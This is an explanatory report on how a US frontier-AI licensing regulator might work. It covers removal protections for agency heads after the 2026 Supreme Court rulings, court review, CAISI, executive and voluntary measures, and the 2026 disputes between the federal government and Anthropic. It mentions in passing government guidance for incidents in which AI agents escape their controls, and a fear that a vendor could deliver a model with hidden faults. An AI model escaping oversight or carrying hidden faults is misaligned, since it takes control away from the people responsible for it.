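# A national frontier-AI regulator in the United States: dismissal of its head, licensing powers and court review

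## What the regulator would do and who could dismiss its head

A frontier-AI regulator is a public body with legal power to approve, refuse or halt the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Bills in Congress usually define these models by the amount of computing power used to train them. As of December 2026 the United States has no such regulator, only a small testing centre in the Commerce Department, an executive order, a voluntary accord with six companies, and several bills that Congress has not passed. Most of the argument about a stronger body concerns old problems of American administrative law: who may dismiss the official in charge, how much Congress may leave to that official's judgment, and what a court can do when a company objects.

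### Licences, emergency orders and fines

The main powers proposed for the regulator resemble those that already apply to restaurants. A restaurant cannot open without a health permit, even if its kitchen is clean. A release licence would similarly require a developer to get government approval before releasing a frontier model. If the official responsible did not answer, the developer could not release the model, unless the law set a deadline after which silence counted as approval.

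An emergency order temporarily suspends or restricts an AI model because of an urgent danger. It works like a health inspector's order to close an operating restaurant when sewage backs up into the kitchen. The restaurant closes immediately, and the argument about whether that was necessary comes later.

A fine is the mildest of these powers. An inspector can fine a restaurant for a refrigerator that runs too warm and let it stay open. A developer might likewise be fined for failing to report a safety incident while its model stayed available to customers. But fines come after the event, when no payment can undo a catastrophe, and a rich company may decide to pay and carry on. Licensing applies beforehand, so every developer has to wait, including those whose models are harmless.

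### Where an agency's power comes from

A US agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. The President can issue an executive order telling agencies how to use powers they already hold, but the order must be authorised by a statute or the Constitution. A President who wanted to ban the release of models without a federal licence would have to find an existing law that allowed this or ask Congress for a new one.

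The statute that creates an agency also determines who runs it, within constitutional limits. A principal officer is a senior official, such as the Secretary of Commerce, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent and who answers only to the President. An inferior officer works under a principal officer's supervision, and Congress may let a department head appoint one without a Senate vote. An officer's category depends on the actual chain of command. If Congress placed the AI regulator inside the Commerce Department but let the regulator's head issue licence decisions that the Secretary could not reverse, a court might well treat that head as a principal officer, and an appointment by the Secretary alone would then be invalid. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to patent judges in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021).

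The Constitution provides for impeachment but contains no other general rule on dismissing officials. The President can usually remove an official at will, meaning for any reason or none. Whoever appoints an inferior officer can normally dismiss that officer on the same terms. For much of the twentieth century Congress made exceptions. For example, it allowed the President to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Lawyers call this for-cause protection. The Supreme Court ended most of it in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026.

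### What a court does

A company that loses before an agency can usually sue in federal court. The main law is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which sets how agencies must act and how courts review them. The judge checks whether Congress gave the agency the power it used, whether the agency followed the required steps, and whether it considered the relevant facts and gave a rational explanation, without evaluating the model or deciding afresh whether it is safe. The test of the agency's reasoning is called arbitrary-and-capricious review. If the agency fails any of these tests, the court normally sends the decision back, and the agency may try again, sometimes reaching the same result with better reasons.

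All this takes months, and can take years with appeals. A company that cannot wait may ask for a preliminary injunction, which blocks the agency's action while the case goes on, or a stay, which suspends the decision during review. A judge can grant either within days, but with little evidence in the record and little time to learn what the model can do.

### The trade-off

The regulator's head might refuse a licence to a company whose owner is close to the President. For-cause protection would let the head keep the job despite anger over the decision, so the head would not have to weigh the refusal against the likelihood of being dismissed. The same applies to approving a model from a company that the President dislikes.

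But a head who is protected from dismissal may block useful models out of timidity or approve dangerous ones, and may stay in office for years after voters elect a President who promised the opposite. Voters cannot dismiss the head themselves, and electing a new President does them little good if the President cannot dismiss the head either.

Court review catches some mistakes and abuses, and it makes officials write down reasons they might otherwise never have had to think of. But it takes time, and who is harmed by the delay depends on whether the model can be used during the case. If a safe model is kept off the market, its developer loses months of sales and customers can't use it. If a judge suspends the agency's order and the agency was right, a dangerous model stays in use.

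### CAISI, the testing centre

The closest thing to a federal AI regulator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards laboratory within the Commerce Department. The center recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with President Trump's preferred term for AI.

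NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include reaching voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and helping industry write voluntary standards. The list does not include issuing licences, shutdown orders or fines. Some people would like to turn the centre into a regulator, although one of its tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

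The centre's turnover in 2026 illustrates what can happen when an agency's head has no protection from dismissal. In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and replaced him almost at once with Chris Fall. Accounts of the reason differ. A department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to go a different way. The trade publication MeriTalk relays a *Washington Post* report that Burns lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Neither account mentions neglect or misconduct. Fall resigned after three months, as the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios in *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

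In November the centre still had no permanent director. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Two former officials told the news agency that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could soften or bury the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the President might bring it more prominence and money. The centre sits inside NIST and its director has had no visible protection from dismissal, so it is not legally independent, although the Associated Press calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department.

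The centre still publishes some of its work, so the same story's claim that it no longer publishes its research is a little too strong. In October, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten practices for developers whose AI agents escape their controls. All ten are voluntary, including notifying the government. On 24 November the centre released a draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), on measuring how much a model adds to what its users can do. This guidance on methods does not replace public reports on how safely particular models performed, though, and members of Congress had complained in August that those reports had disappeared.

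A comparison with cars, which the Associated Press also makes, helps show how far CAISI is from being a regulator. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets binding safety standards, but it does not license cars before release. Carmakers certify their own compliance, and the agency can order a recall afterwards. CAISI tests AI models but cannot set binding standards or order recalls.

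### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. A developer may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This limited release may come well before the public launch.

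Section 3(c) states that these provisions do not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use this part of the order to impose one, but Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later President could revoke the order. Another clause denies everyone any right to enforce the order in court, so a developer unhappy with its treatment during the 30 days could not sue under the order itself.

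In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, so the government has some power even without a licensing law.

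Outsiders have had little chance to judge how the voluntary scheme works. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The September accord and its deadlines

The companies' latest promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (now listed by the White House as SpaceX). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of checks the companies agreed to: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

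The accord is not legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding" and its text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. It covers only the companies that signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

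Five days after the signing, Trump named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to the President and the White House chief of staff (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work, and commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's council of science advisers (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027.

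The task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and still have no findings for a long time. The accord gives the government no penalty to impose on a company that misses the deadline.

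### Congress

Only Congress can pass a licensing law to fill the gap, and it has made little progress. In June 2026 the House science committee approved ten AI bills with support from both parties. *AI* (2026), a monthly review by the law firm Mintz, describes them as groundwork in research, training and voluntary guidance, with no prescriptive regulatory requirements. More ambitious bills are pending, including some that would create a frontier-AI regulator, but lawmakers have not agreed on the core of a final law or whether it should override state rules, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

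Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. These margins are large by recent standards but too small to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Most Senate bills also need 60 votes to reach a final vote. Creating a regulator before Trump's term ends in January 2029 would therefore require either his signature or a good many Republican votes. Trump, or an official he had appointed, would also most likely choose its first head.

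## What the Supreme Court decided in 2026 about dismissing agency heads

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in one case that Congress cannot protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from being dismissed by the President without cause, and in another that it can protect governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. An AI licensing body would look much more like the FTC, so Congress probably could no longer protect its head this way.

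### The earlier cases

In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before a President could dismiss a postmaster. President Wilson had dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate, and Myers sued unsuccessfully for his pay. Chief Justice Taft, a former President, wrote that a President responsible for carrying out the laws must be able to remove the people who help to do it.

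Nine years later the Court ruled against the President in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, in a one-line letter that gave no legal cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his pay and won unanimously. The Court said that the FTC helped Congress by investigating and helped the courts by judging cases, so its work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and its members used none of the President's executive power. Congress had created its first commission with for-cause protection in 1887, and it created many more after *Humphrey's*.

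*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) upheld protection from dismissal for an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials. The Court treated the counsel as an inferior officer and applied a looser test, whether the protection interfered too much with the President's own work. But it admitted in a footnote that the powers the FTC held in 1935 would count as executive by 1988, at least to some degree. That undercut the reasoning of *Humphrey's*, although the ruling stood for another 38 years.

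The Court then began to cut back protection from dismissal. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) it rejected two layers of protection. The Securities and Exchange Commission could dismiss members of an accounting board only for cause, and the Court assumed that the President could dismiss the commissioners only for cause too. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) it struck down protection for the head of an agency led by one person. The Court by then recognised only two exceptions to at-will removal, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. One covered expert commissions without substantial executive power, and the other covered inferior officers with limited duties and no authority over policy.

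### The argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts ruled for her because *Humphrey's* concerned the same agency and the same clause. The Supreme Court reversed those rulings 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

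Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, started from the text of Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one President and requires the President to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Nobody can do this alone, so Congress creates offices and the President fills them with assistants. Roberts reasoned that if an assistant could use the President's power against the President's wishes, the executive branch would no longer have one head, and voters would find it harder to know whom to blame. Most of the early states had weak governors who needed the consent of a council, and the framers had seen how well a council could hide a governor's faults.

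This argument has an obvious gap, because the Constitution does not mention a power to dismiss officials. To fill it, Roberts relied on a debate in the first Congress, known as the Decision of 1789. The House was writing a bill for a department of foreign affairs and had to settle who could dismiss its secretary. Some members thought the Senate had to agree. Others thought Congress could choose any arrangement. James Madison argued that dismissal was part of the executive power, so Congress had no right to reduce it.

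The draft bill said that the secretary was "to be removable by the President". Madison's side replaced these words, which might suggest that Congress was granting the power, with a clause that assumed the President already had it. Congress did the same for the departments of war and the treasury. Roberts treats this as an early and authoritative reading of the Constitution, which Presidents from Washington to Jackson accepted.

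Roberts first read *Humphrey's* narrowly, as a ruling about agencies that use no executive power, and then overruled whatever remained of it. Slaughter had argued that Congress relied on the ruling for 90 years when it designed agencies. Roberts replied that this reliance was the problem, because an agency shielded from the President tends to become more dependent on Congress, which had gained power that the Constitution gives to someone else.

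### An imagined AI licensing commission

Roberts pointed to three powers that make the FTC's work executive. The agency writes binding rules, such as those defining unfair or deceptive business practices. It judges cases in-house and can issue an order against a company, backed by fines, before the case reaches a court. It also sues companies in federal court, where it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025.

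Suppose Congress creates an AI licensing commission modeled on the FTC. It has five members, no more than three from one party. They serve seven-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause.

The commission writes a rule requiring any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power to pass a test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. A developer applies for a licence, but its model fails the test, and the commission refuses the licence after hearing the developer's objections. The developer releases the model anyway, so the commission sues for a fine and a court order to withdraw it. The commission has then used all three of the FTC's powers, and the clause protecting its heads from dismissal would fail.

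Congress could take away some of these powers by writing the computing threshold and the test into the statute and leaving the lawsuits to the Justice Department. The commission would still decide which companies may release their products. Roberts described the power to issue final decisions in such cases as executive, and wrote more broadly that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. Refusing a licence fits that description well. He did not set out a formal test or say that an agency must have all three powers for at-will removal to apply, and the Congressional Research Service reads the ruling to mean that each power requires it.

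An AI commission's expertise and balance between the parties would not protect its members from dismissal either, since the FTC was supposed to have both. The closest existing body is probably the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, named it among the commissions that will now probably come under the President's control.

The ruling does not forbid fixed terms or seats for both parties, but these matter less without protection from dismissal. A President could dismiss every member from the other party and leave their seats empty. By the day of the ruling, the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans.

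### What the Court left open

Roberts declined to define the outer limits of executive power because the FTC clearly fell within them. He noted that some bodies only investigate and inform Congress, and that some functions have traditionally been outside the executive branch. He also did not decide the position of judges on bodies such as the Tax Court, which Congress created outside the ordinary judiciary. Justice Thomas joined the rest of the opinion but not this part. Designs for an AI regulator that might keep some independence depend on these possible exceptions.

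A more practical uncertainty is whether the President may also dismiss inferior officers. The decision does not directly address them or the civil service, but it "opens the door" to arguments that he may dismiss them too, according to Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026), a law firm's summary. This would matter if the AI regulator sat inside the Commerce Department and the Secretary appointed and supervised its head. Older cases, which still stand, allow Congress to limit the Secretary's power to dismiss some inferior officers. Much of the reasoning in *Slaughter* points against those cases, because if every official who uses executive power must answer to the President, it is hard to see why an official one level down should be exempt.

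It is also unclear whether the President could dismiss such a head directly or would have to order the Secretary to do it. The difference may be small in practice, because the President can dismiss a Secretary who refuses and appoint another.

### The dissent

Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, thought the Constitution's silence should have decided the case the other way. The only method of removal it describes is impeachment, which it gives to Congress. The majority argued that the power to dismiss follows from the power to appoint, but the President needs the Senate's consent to appoint senior officials, which suggests that the power to dismiss them is shared too. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist*, a series of essays supporting the Constitution, that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint". Roberts answered that "displace" might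 have meant "replace", and that Hamilton had in any case taken the President's side by 1793.

She also read the 1789 debate more narrowly, arguing that the House discussed whether the President had the power to dismiss officials but did not settle whether Congress could limit it. Roberts thought these were the same question, because if the power comes from the Constitution, Congress can no more limit it than it can limit the power to pardon.

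The record of 1789 is good evidence that the President has some power to dismiss officials without asking the Senate, but weaker evidence that this power covers members of commissions. The House was creating departments under the President's direct control, and nobody was considering a body of experts from both parties with the power to license a product. Madison's statement that Congress could not "diminish or modify" the power supports Roberts. But Madison was one speaker among several, and the text Congress passed does not include this limit on its authority.

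Sotomayor also argued that Congress and more than a dozen Presidents had built agencies like the FTC over 140 years, and that companies and the public had come to expect decisions that did not depend wholly on political favour. She added that Presidents still had plenty of influence through budgets, appointments and the choice of a chair, and could dismiss a commissioner who did the job badly. Roberts replied that long practice cannot make an unconstitutional arrangement lawful. The Court had said the same in 1983, when it struck down provisions that let one chamber of Congress cancel executive decisions, even though Congress had enacted nearly 300 of them.

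He also pressed Slaughter to say where Congress's power to limit dismissals would end. Her lawyers had proposed that courts should accept any "reasonable" limit. Under that rule, he wrote, Congress could take over the Department of Commerce or most of the Department of Justice. This is a fair objection to the dissent, which offers no sharp line. But Congress had been free to pass such laws for 90 years and had not applied them to those departments.

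The majority's answer is the one that matters for an AI bill, because lower courts must follow *Slaughter* whatever they think of the history. Only the Supreme Court or a constitutional amendment can change that ruling.

### The Federal Reserve exception in *Trump v. Cook*

The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors has seven members with 14-year terms, whom the President may remove only "for cause". In August 2025 the head of a federal housing agency accused one of them, Lisa Cook, of mortgage fraud, alleging that she had claimed two homes as her main residence in 2021, before she joined the board. Trump posted online that she must resign, and on 25 August he sent her a letter of dismissal. A district judge ordered that she stay in office while she challenged the dismissal.

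In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to suspend that order. Roberts also wrote this opinion. Only he and Justice Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

The government did not argue that the Federal Reserve's protection was unconstitutional, but Thomas did in dissent. Roberts answered him by citing the history of the national banks. The first Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 and put it under directors who answered to private shareholders. Congress chartered a second bank in 1816, and the President appointed only five of its 25 directors. Roberts wrote that the founders feared politicians would manipulate the currency for short-term gain, and that the Federal Reserve continues their solution in a more complicated economy.

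Roberts wrote in a footnote that the Court was not suggesting that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. This discourages Congress from giving AI licensing to the Federal Reserve so that the regulator shares the Fed's protection against dismissal, but does not quite forbid it. A developer challenging such a transfer would cite the footnote prominently.

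#### What counts as cause

The government argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence would justify dismissal. Cook argued that only poor performance in office, or being ineligible for the job in the first place, would. The Court rejected both positions and did not give a full definition of its own. It required a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The main question is whether the reason shows that the governor is unfit, or whether the President simply wants someone more agreeable.

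Suppose an AI regulator's head could lawfully have the same protection. Taking money from a developer with a pending application would surely be cause for dismissal, but refusing a licence the President wanted granted would not be. An old mistake on a private tax form would be harder to judge. Roberts warned that small failings can become pretexts, and an official who knows this may think about it before every vote.

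The President must also give notice and a hearing before the dismissal. The Court took this rule from two cases of 1901 and 1903, under which both are essential when an official serves for a fixed term. A term counts as fixed only if the official has some protection from dismissal during it. The hearing can be modest. Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding, all of which could be in writing. Trump's post met none of these requirements. He may start again and follow the procedure, and a court could then review whether the cause was good enough. The Court did not decide whether Cook had committed fraud.

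#### Who stays in office during the case

A lawsuit over a dismissal can outlast the official's term, so it matters who does the job in the meantime. Under *Cook*, a judge may keep the official in office during the lawsuit if the official meets the usual requirements for a preliminary injunction, including a good chance of winning the case.

The Court had allowed other dismissed officials to be kept out of office during their cases. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), it suspended orders that had returned two officials to their posts, one on the National Labor Relations Board and the other on a board that hears civil servants' complaints. The majority said that the government was likely to show that both boards use considerable executive power. It also thought that the government risked more harm if a dismissed official kept using that power than a wrongly dismissed official did from being kept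 out of the job. And it wanted to avoid repeatedly removing and reinstating people while the cases went on. Later that year, without a written explanation, the Court also suspended the order that protected Slaughter, and she was out of office for the rest of her case.

The likely result of each case explains most of the difference. The Court seemed to doubt the protection clauses in *Wilcox* and *Slaughter*, but thought the clause protecting Cook was valid and that Trump had probably broken it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes another case, in which the Court let the head of the Copyright Office stay in her post during her lawsuit but said this was not a ruling on the merits.

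The Court's reasoning about harm in *Wilcox* and *Cook* is harder to reconcile. The majority in *Wilcox* reasoned that the government risks harm whenever a dismissed official keeps executive power, and the same should have been true of Cook. Justice Jackson, who agreed with the result in *Cook*, denied that this was a real injury. A dismissed member of an AI licensing commission would in any case be in Slaughter's position. The member could sue, but would probably have to leave at once, and the remaining commissioners would decide the pending licences.

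### Do the two rulings conflict?

Justices on both sides thought so. Thomas pointed out that the Federal Reserve Board writes binding rules, including limits on debit card fees. It imposes fines and bans individuals from banking. These are much the same powers that made the FTC executive. The early national banks had no such authority over anyone, he wrote, so they cannot justify it now. Barrett saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter* and thought the question deserved more than a few paragraphs. Sotomayor, from the other side, asked why monetary policy should be the only subject exempt from the rule, and how closely the Federal Reserve must still resemble its predecessors.

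The complaint is largely right. If a court applied only the reasoning about the FTC's three powers, the Federal Reserve would lose its protection too. The rulings are consistent only if a long history can exempt an agency that would otherwise lose, and even then the history supports an exemption for monetary policy much better than one for fines and bans. Roberts accepted the Federal Reserve's "existing enforcement authorities" without explaining how the early banks support them.

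Kavanaugh was more open about the practical reason, writing that even temporary doubt about the Federal Reserve's independence could cause political upheaval and turmoil in the world's economies. That is a strong argument for settling the matter quickly, but a much weaker one for thinking that the Constitution treats interest rates differently from consumer protection or AI.

The conflict does little to help an AI regulator, though. A later Court could resolve it by removing the Federal Reserve's protection, which would leave no exception for the regulator to claim. Or it could keep the exception but require an agency to have a predecessor from the founding era. The Congressional Research Service thinks the Court may look for such predecessors when it considers other agencies, and it is hard to think of one that licensed anything like a frontier model. The regulator would benefit only if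 the Court resolved the conflict in Sotomayor's favour and overruled *Slaughter*.

### What happens to the regulator's decisions

Congress might still put a clause protecting the agency's head from dismissal in an AI bill, hoping that the law will change or that nobody will object. If a court strikes the clause down, the rest of the agency will probably survive, because courts can sever an invalid clause and leave the rest of the statute in force. The Supreme Court did this in *Free Enterprise Fund* and *Seila Law*, and Roberts described the approach in *Slaughter*. He left open the possibility of arguing, in a suitable case, that Congress would have preferred no agency to one under the President's control.

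Congress might grant a regulator a strong licensing power only because its head would be independent. If a court then struck down the head's protection from dismissal but left the power in place, an official whom the President can dismiss would hold it. Justice Gorsuch raised a similar worry about existing agencies in his concurrence. Congress can guard against this outcome by stating in the statute that the licensing power ends if the protection is struck down. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), three justices said that courts should follow such a clause except in extraordinary circumstances.

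#### A developer that is refused a licence

If the imagined commission refused a developer a licence by three votes to two, the developer could argue that the refusal was void because the commissioners were unconstitutionally protected from dismissal when they voted.

*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) makes it difficult to overturn an agency's actions because its head was unconstitutionally protected from dismissal. Shareholders in the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had challenged an arrangement that sent nearly all the companies' profits to the Treasury. The agency overseeing the companies had a single director, whom the President could dismiss only for cause. The Court agreed that this protection was unconstitutional but would not cancel the arrangement for that reason alone. The directors had been properly appointed, so they had the authority to act. The shareholders had to show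 that the protection itself had harmed them.

The Court gave two examples of what might count. A President might try to dismiss the director and fail because a court ruled that there was no cause, or might say publicly that the director would be gone if the law allowed it. The developer therefore needs evidence that the President wanted to dismiss the commission's chair. It would have a case if, for example, the President called the chair a menace to American industry in May and complained that the law made dismissal impossible, and the chair cast the deciding vote against the licence in June. It would almost certainly have no case if the President said nothing or praised the refusal.

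Even a clear statement may not be enough if it comes late. The shareholders in *Collins* relied on a letter Trump wrote after leaving office, saying he would have dismissed the director, but an appeals court ruled against them in 2023. *Slaughter* has probably made the developer's task even harder. A President now has good reason to think that a clause like the commission's is void, and he or she can dismiss the chair straight away, so it is less believable that the clause prevented a dismissal.

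Finding a fault in how the commissioners were appointed would help a developer more than finding one in the rules for removing them. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Court gave a man a new hearing before a different official because the judge in his case had not been properly appointed, and he did not have to prove that a proper appointment would have changed the result. A developer's lawyers would therefore check the appointments before spending much time on the removal rules.

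#### Going to court early

The developer does not always have to wait for the commission's decision before going to court. In *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), the FTC had brought an in-house case against Axon, a maker of Tasers and police body cameras, over its purchase of a competitor. Axon wanted a district court to rule first on whether the commissioners' protection from dismissal was lawful. The FTC said Axon had to finish the agency's process and then appeal. All nine justices sided with Axon on this point. The Court explained that being put through an unlawful proceeding is itself an injury, which a later appeal cannot undo.

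Under *Axon*, a developer can go to court early only to challenge the agency's structure. If it thinks the commission misread a safety test, it must wait and appeal in the ordinary way. The ruling also does not settle what a company gets if it wins. In 2025 one federal appeals court upheld orders that halted labour board cases against SpaceX and two other employers, without requiring them to prove that the board members' protection from dismissal had made any difference. In 2024 another appeals court had refused to halt a product safety case that was challenged on similar grounds.

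The early route best suits a company that wants an agency to leave it alone. If the commission is seeking a fine, a judge who halts the proceeding gives the developer relief, at least for a while. But a licence applicant needs the commission to act, so an order stopping its work would keep the model off the market.

Even a complete victory over the protection clause would not get the applicant a licence. The court would sever the clause, and the commission's refusal would normally stand. Something similar happened to Seila Law, the law firm behind the 2020 case. It had refused to give documents to the consumer bureau, which went to court to enforce its demand. The firm won its constitutional argument in the Supreme Court. But the bureau's director, whom the President could now dismiss at will, approved the demand again, and an appeals court ordered the firm to comply.

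The AI developer might do better if the President supports it. Once the clause protecting commissioners from dismissal is gone, the President can replace those who voted against the developer's application, and the developer can apply again.

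## Two government actions against Anthropic in 2026

The federal government acted twice in 2026 against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, without any licensing law. In February and March, the President and the Defense Department tried to cut the company off from government work after a contract dispute. In June, the Commerce Department restricted its two most capable models so tightly that the company switched them off for everyone. All sides in the debate over an AI regulator cite these episodes.

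### The contract dispute

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Throughout this time, Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

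In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, on the nearly opposite ground that it was essential to national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

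At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and directed his department to make the designation.

The formal decisions followed on 3 March, under two statutes. The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The wording of the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, proved very important. It refers to "any person", rather than an adversary, who may "otherwise manipulate" a product.

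A challenge under the 2018 act must be filed directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in that court and one in a California district court.

### The California rulings

Judge Rita Lin blocked the President's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. She found that Anthropic was likely to win on all three theories she considered: retaliation for speech, denial of due process and violation of the APA. She delayed the injunction for seven days to let the government seek an emergency appeal, according to Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to put the appeal on hold until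 the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on the same grounds, this time with access to the government's records. The records were sparse, and the reasoning behind the designation took up only a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. He dated it 2 March, one working day after Hegseth had announced the decision. The department's regulations required the risk assessment to come from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

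Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The department also tests each new model before using it. The government then cited a different risk, that Anthropic might deliver a future model with hidden faults.

Many software suppliers could do that, but the government argued that Anthropic was different because the department could no longer trust it. The memo attributed this distrust partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated this reasoning as direct evidence that the government was punishing speech.

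The officials' conduct also made it hard to believe they feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". In April, senior White House officials discussed with Anthropic how to use its new Mythos model.

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, not openly refusing a contract term. She also found that Hegseth had merely asserted that no milder measure would work, although the statute required him to consider the alternatives and explain them to Congress. As for due process, Anthropic first learned the factual basis for its designation from the lawsuit, and the government showed no urgency that would excuse the lack of earlier notice. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with the company.

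The judgment does not require the department to buy Claude. The department may still lawfully end its contracts and choose another supplier, as Anthropic had suggested all along.

### The D.C. Circuit rulings

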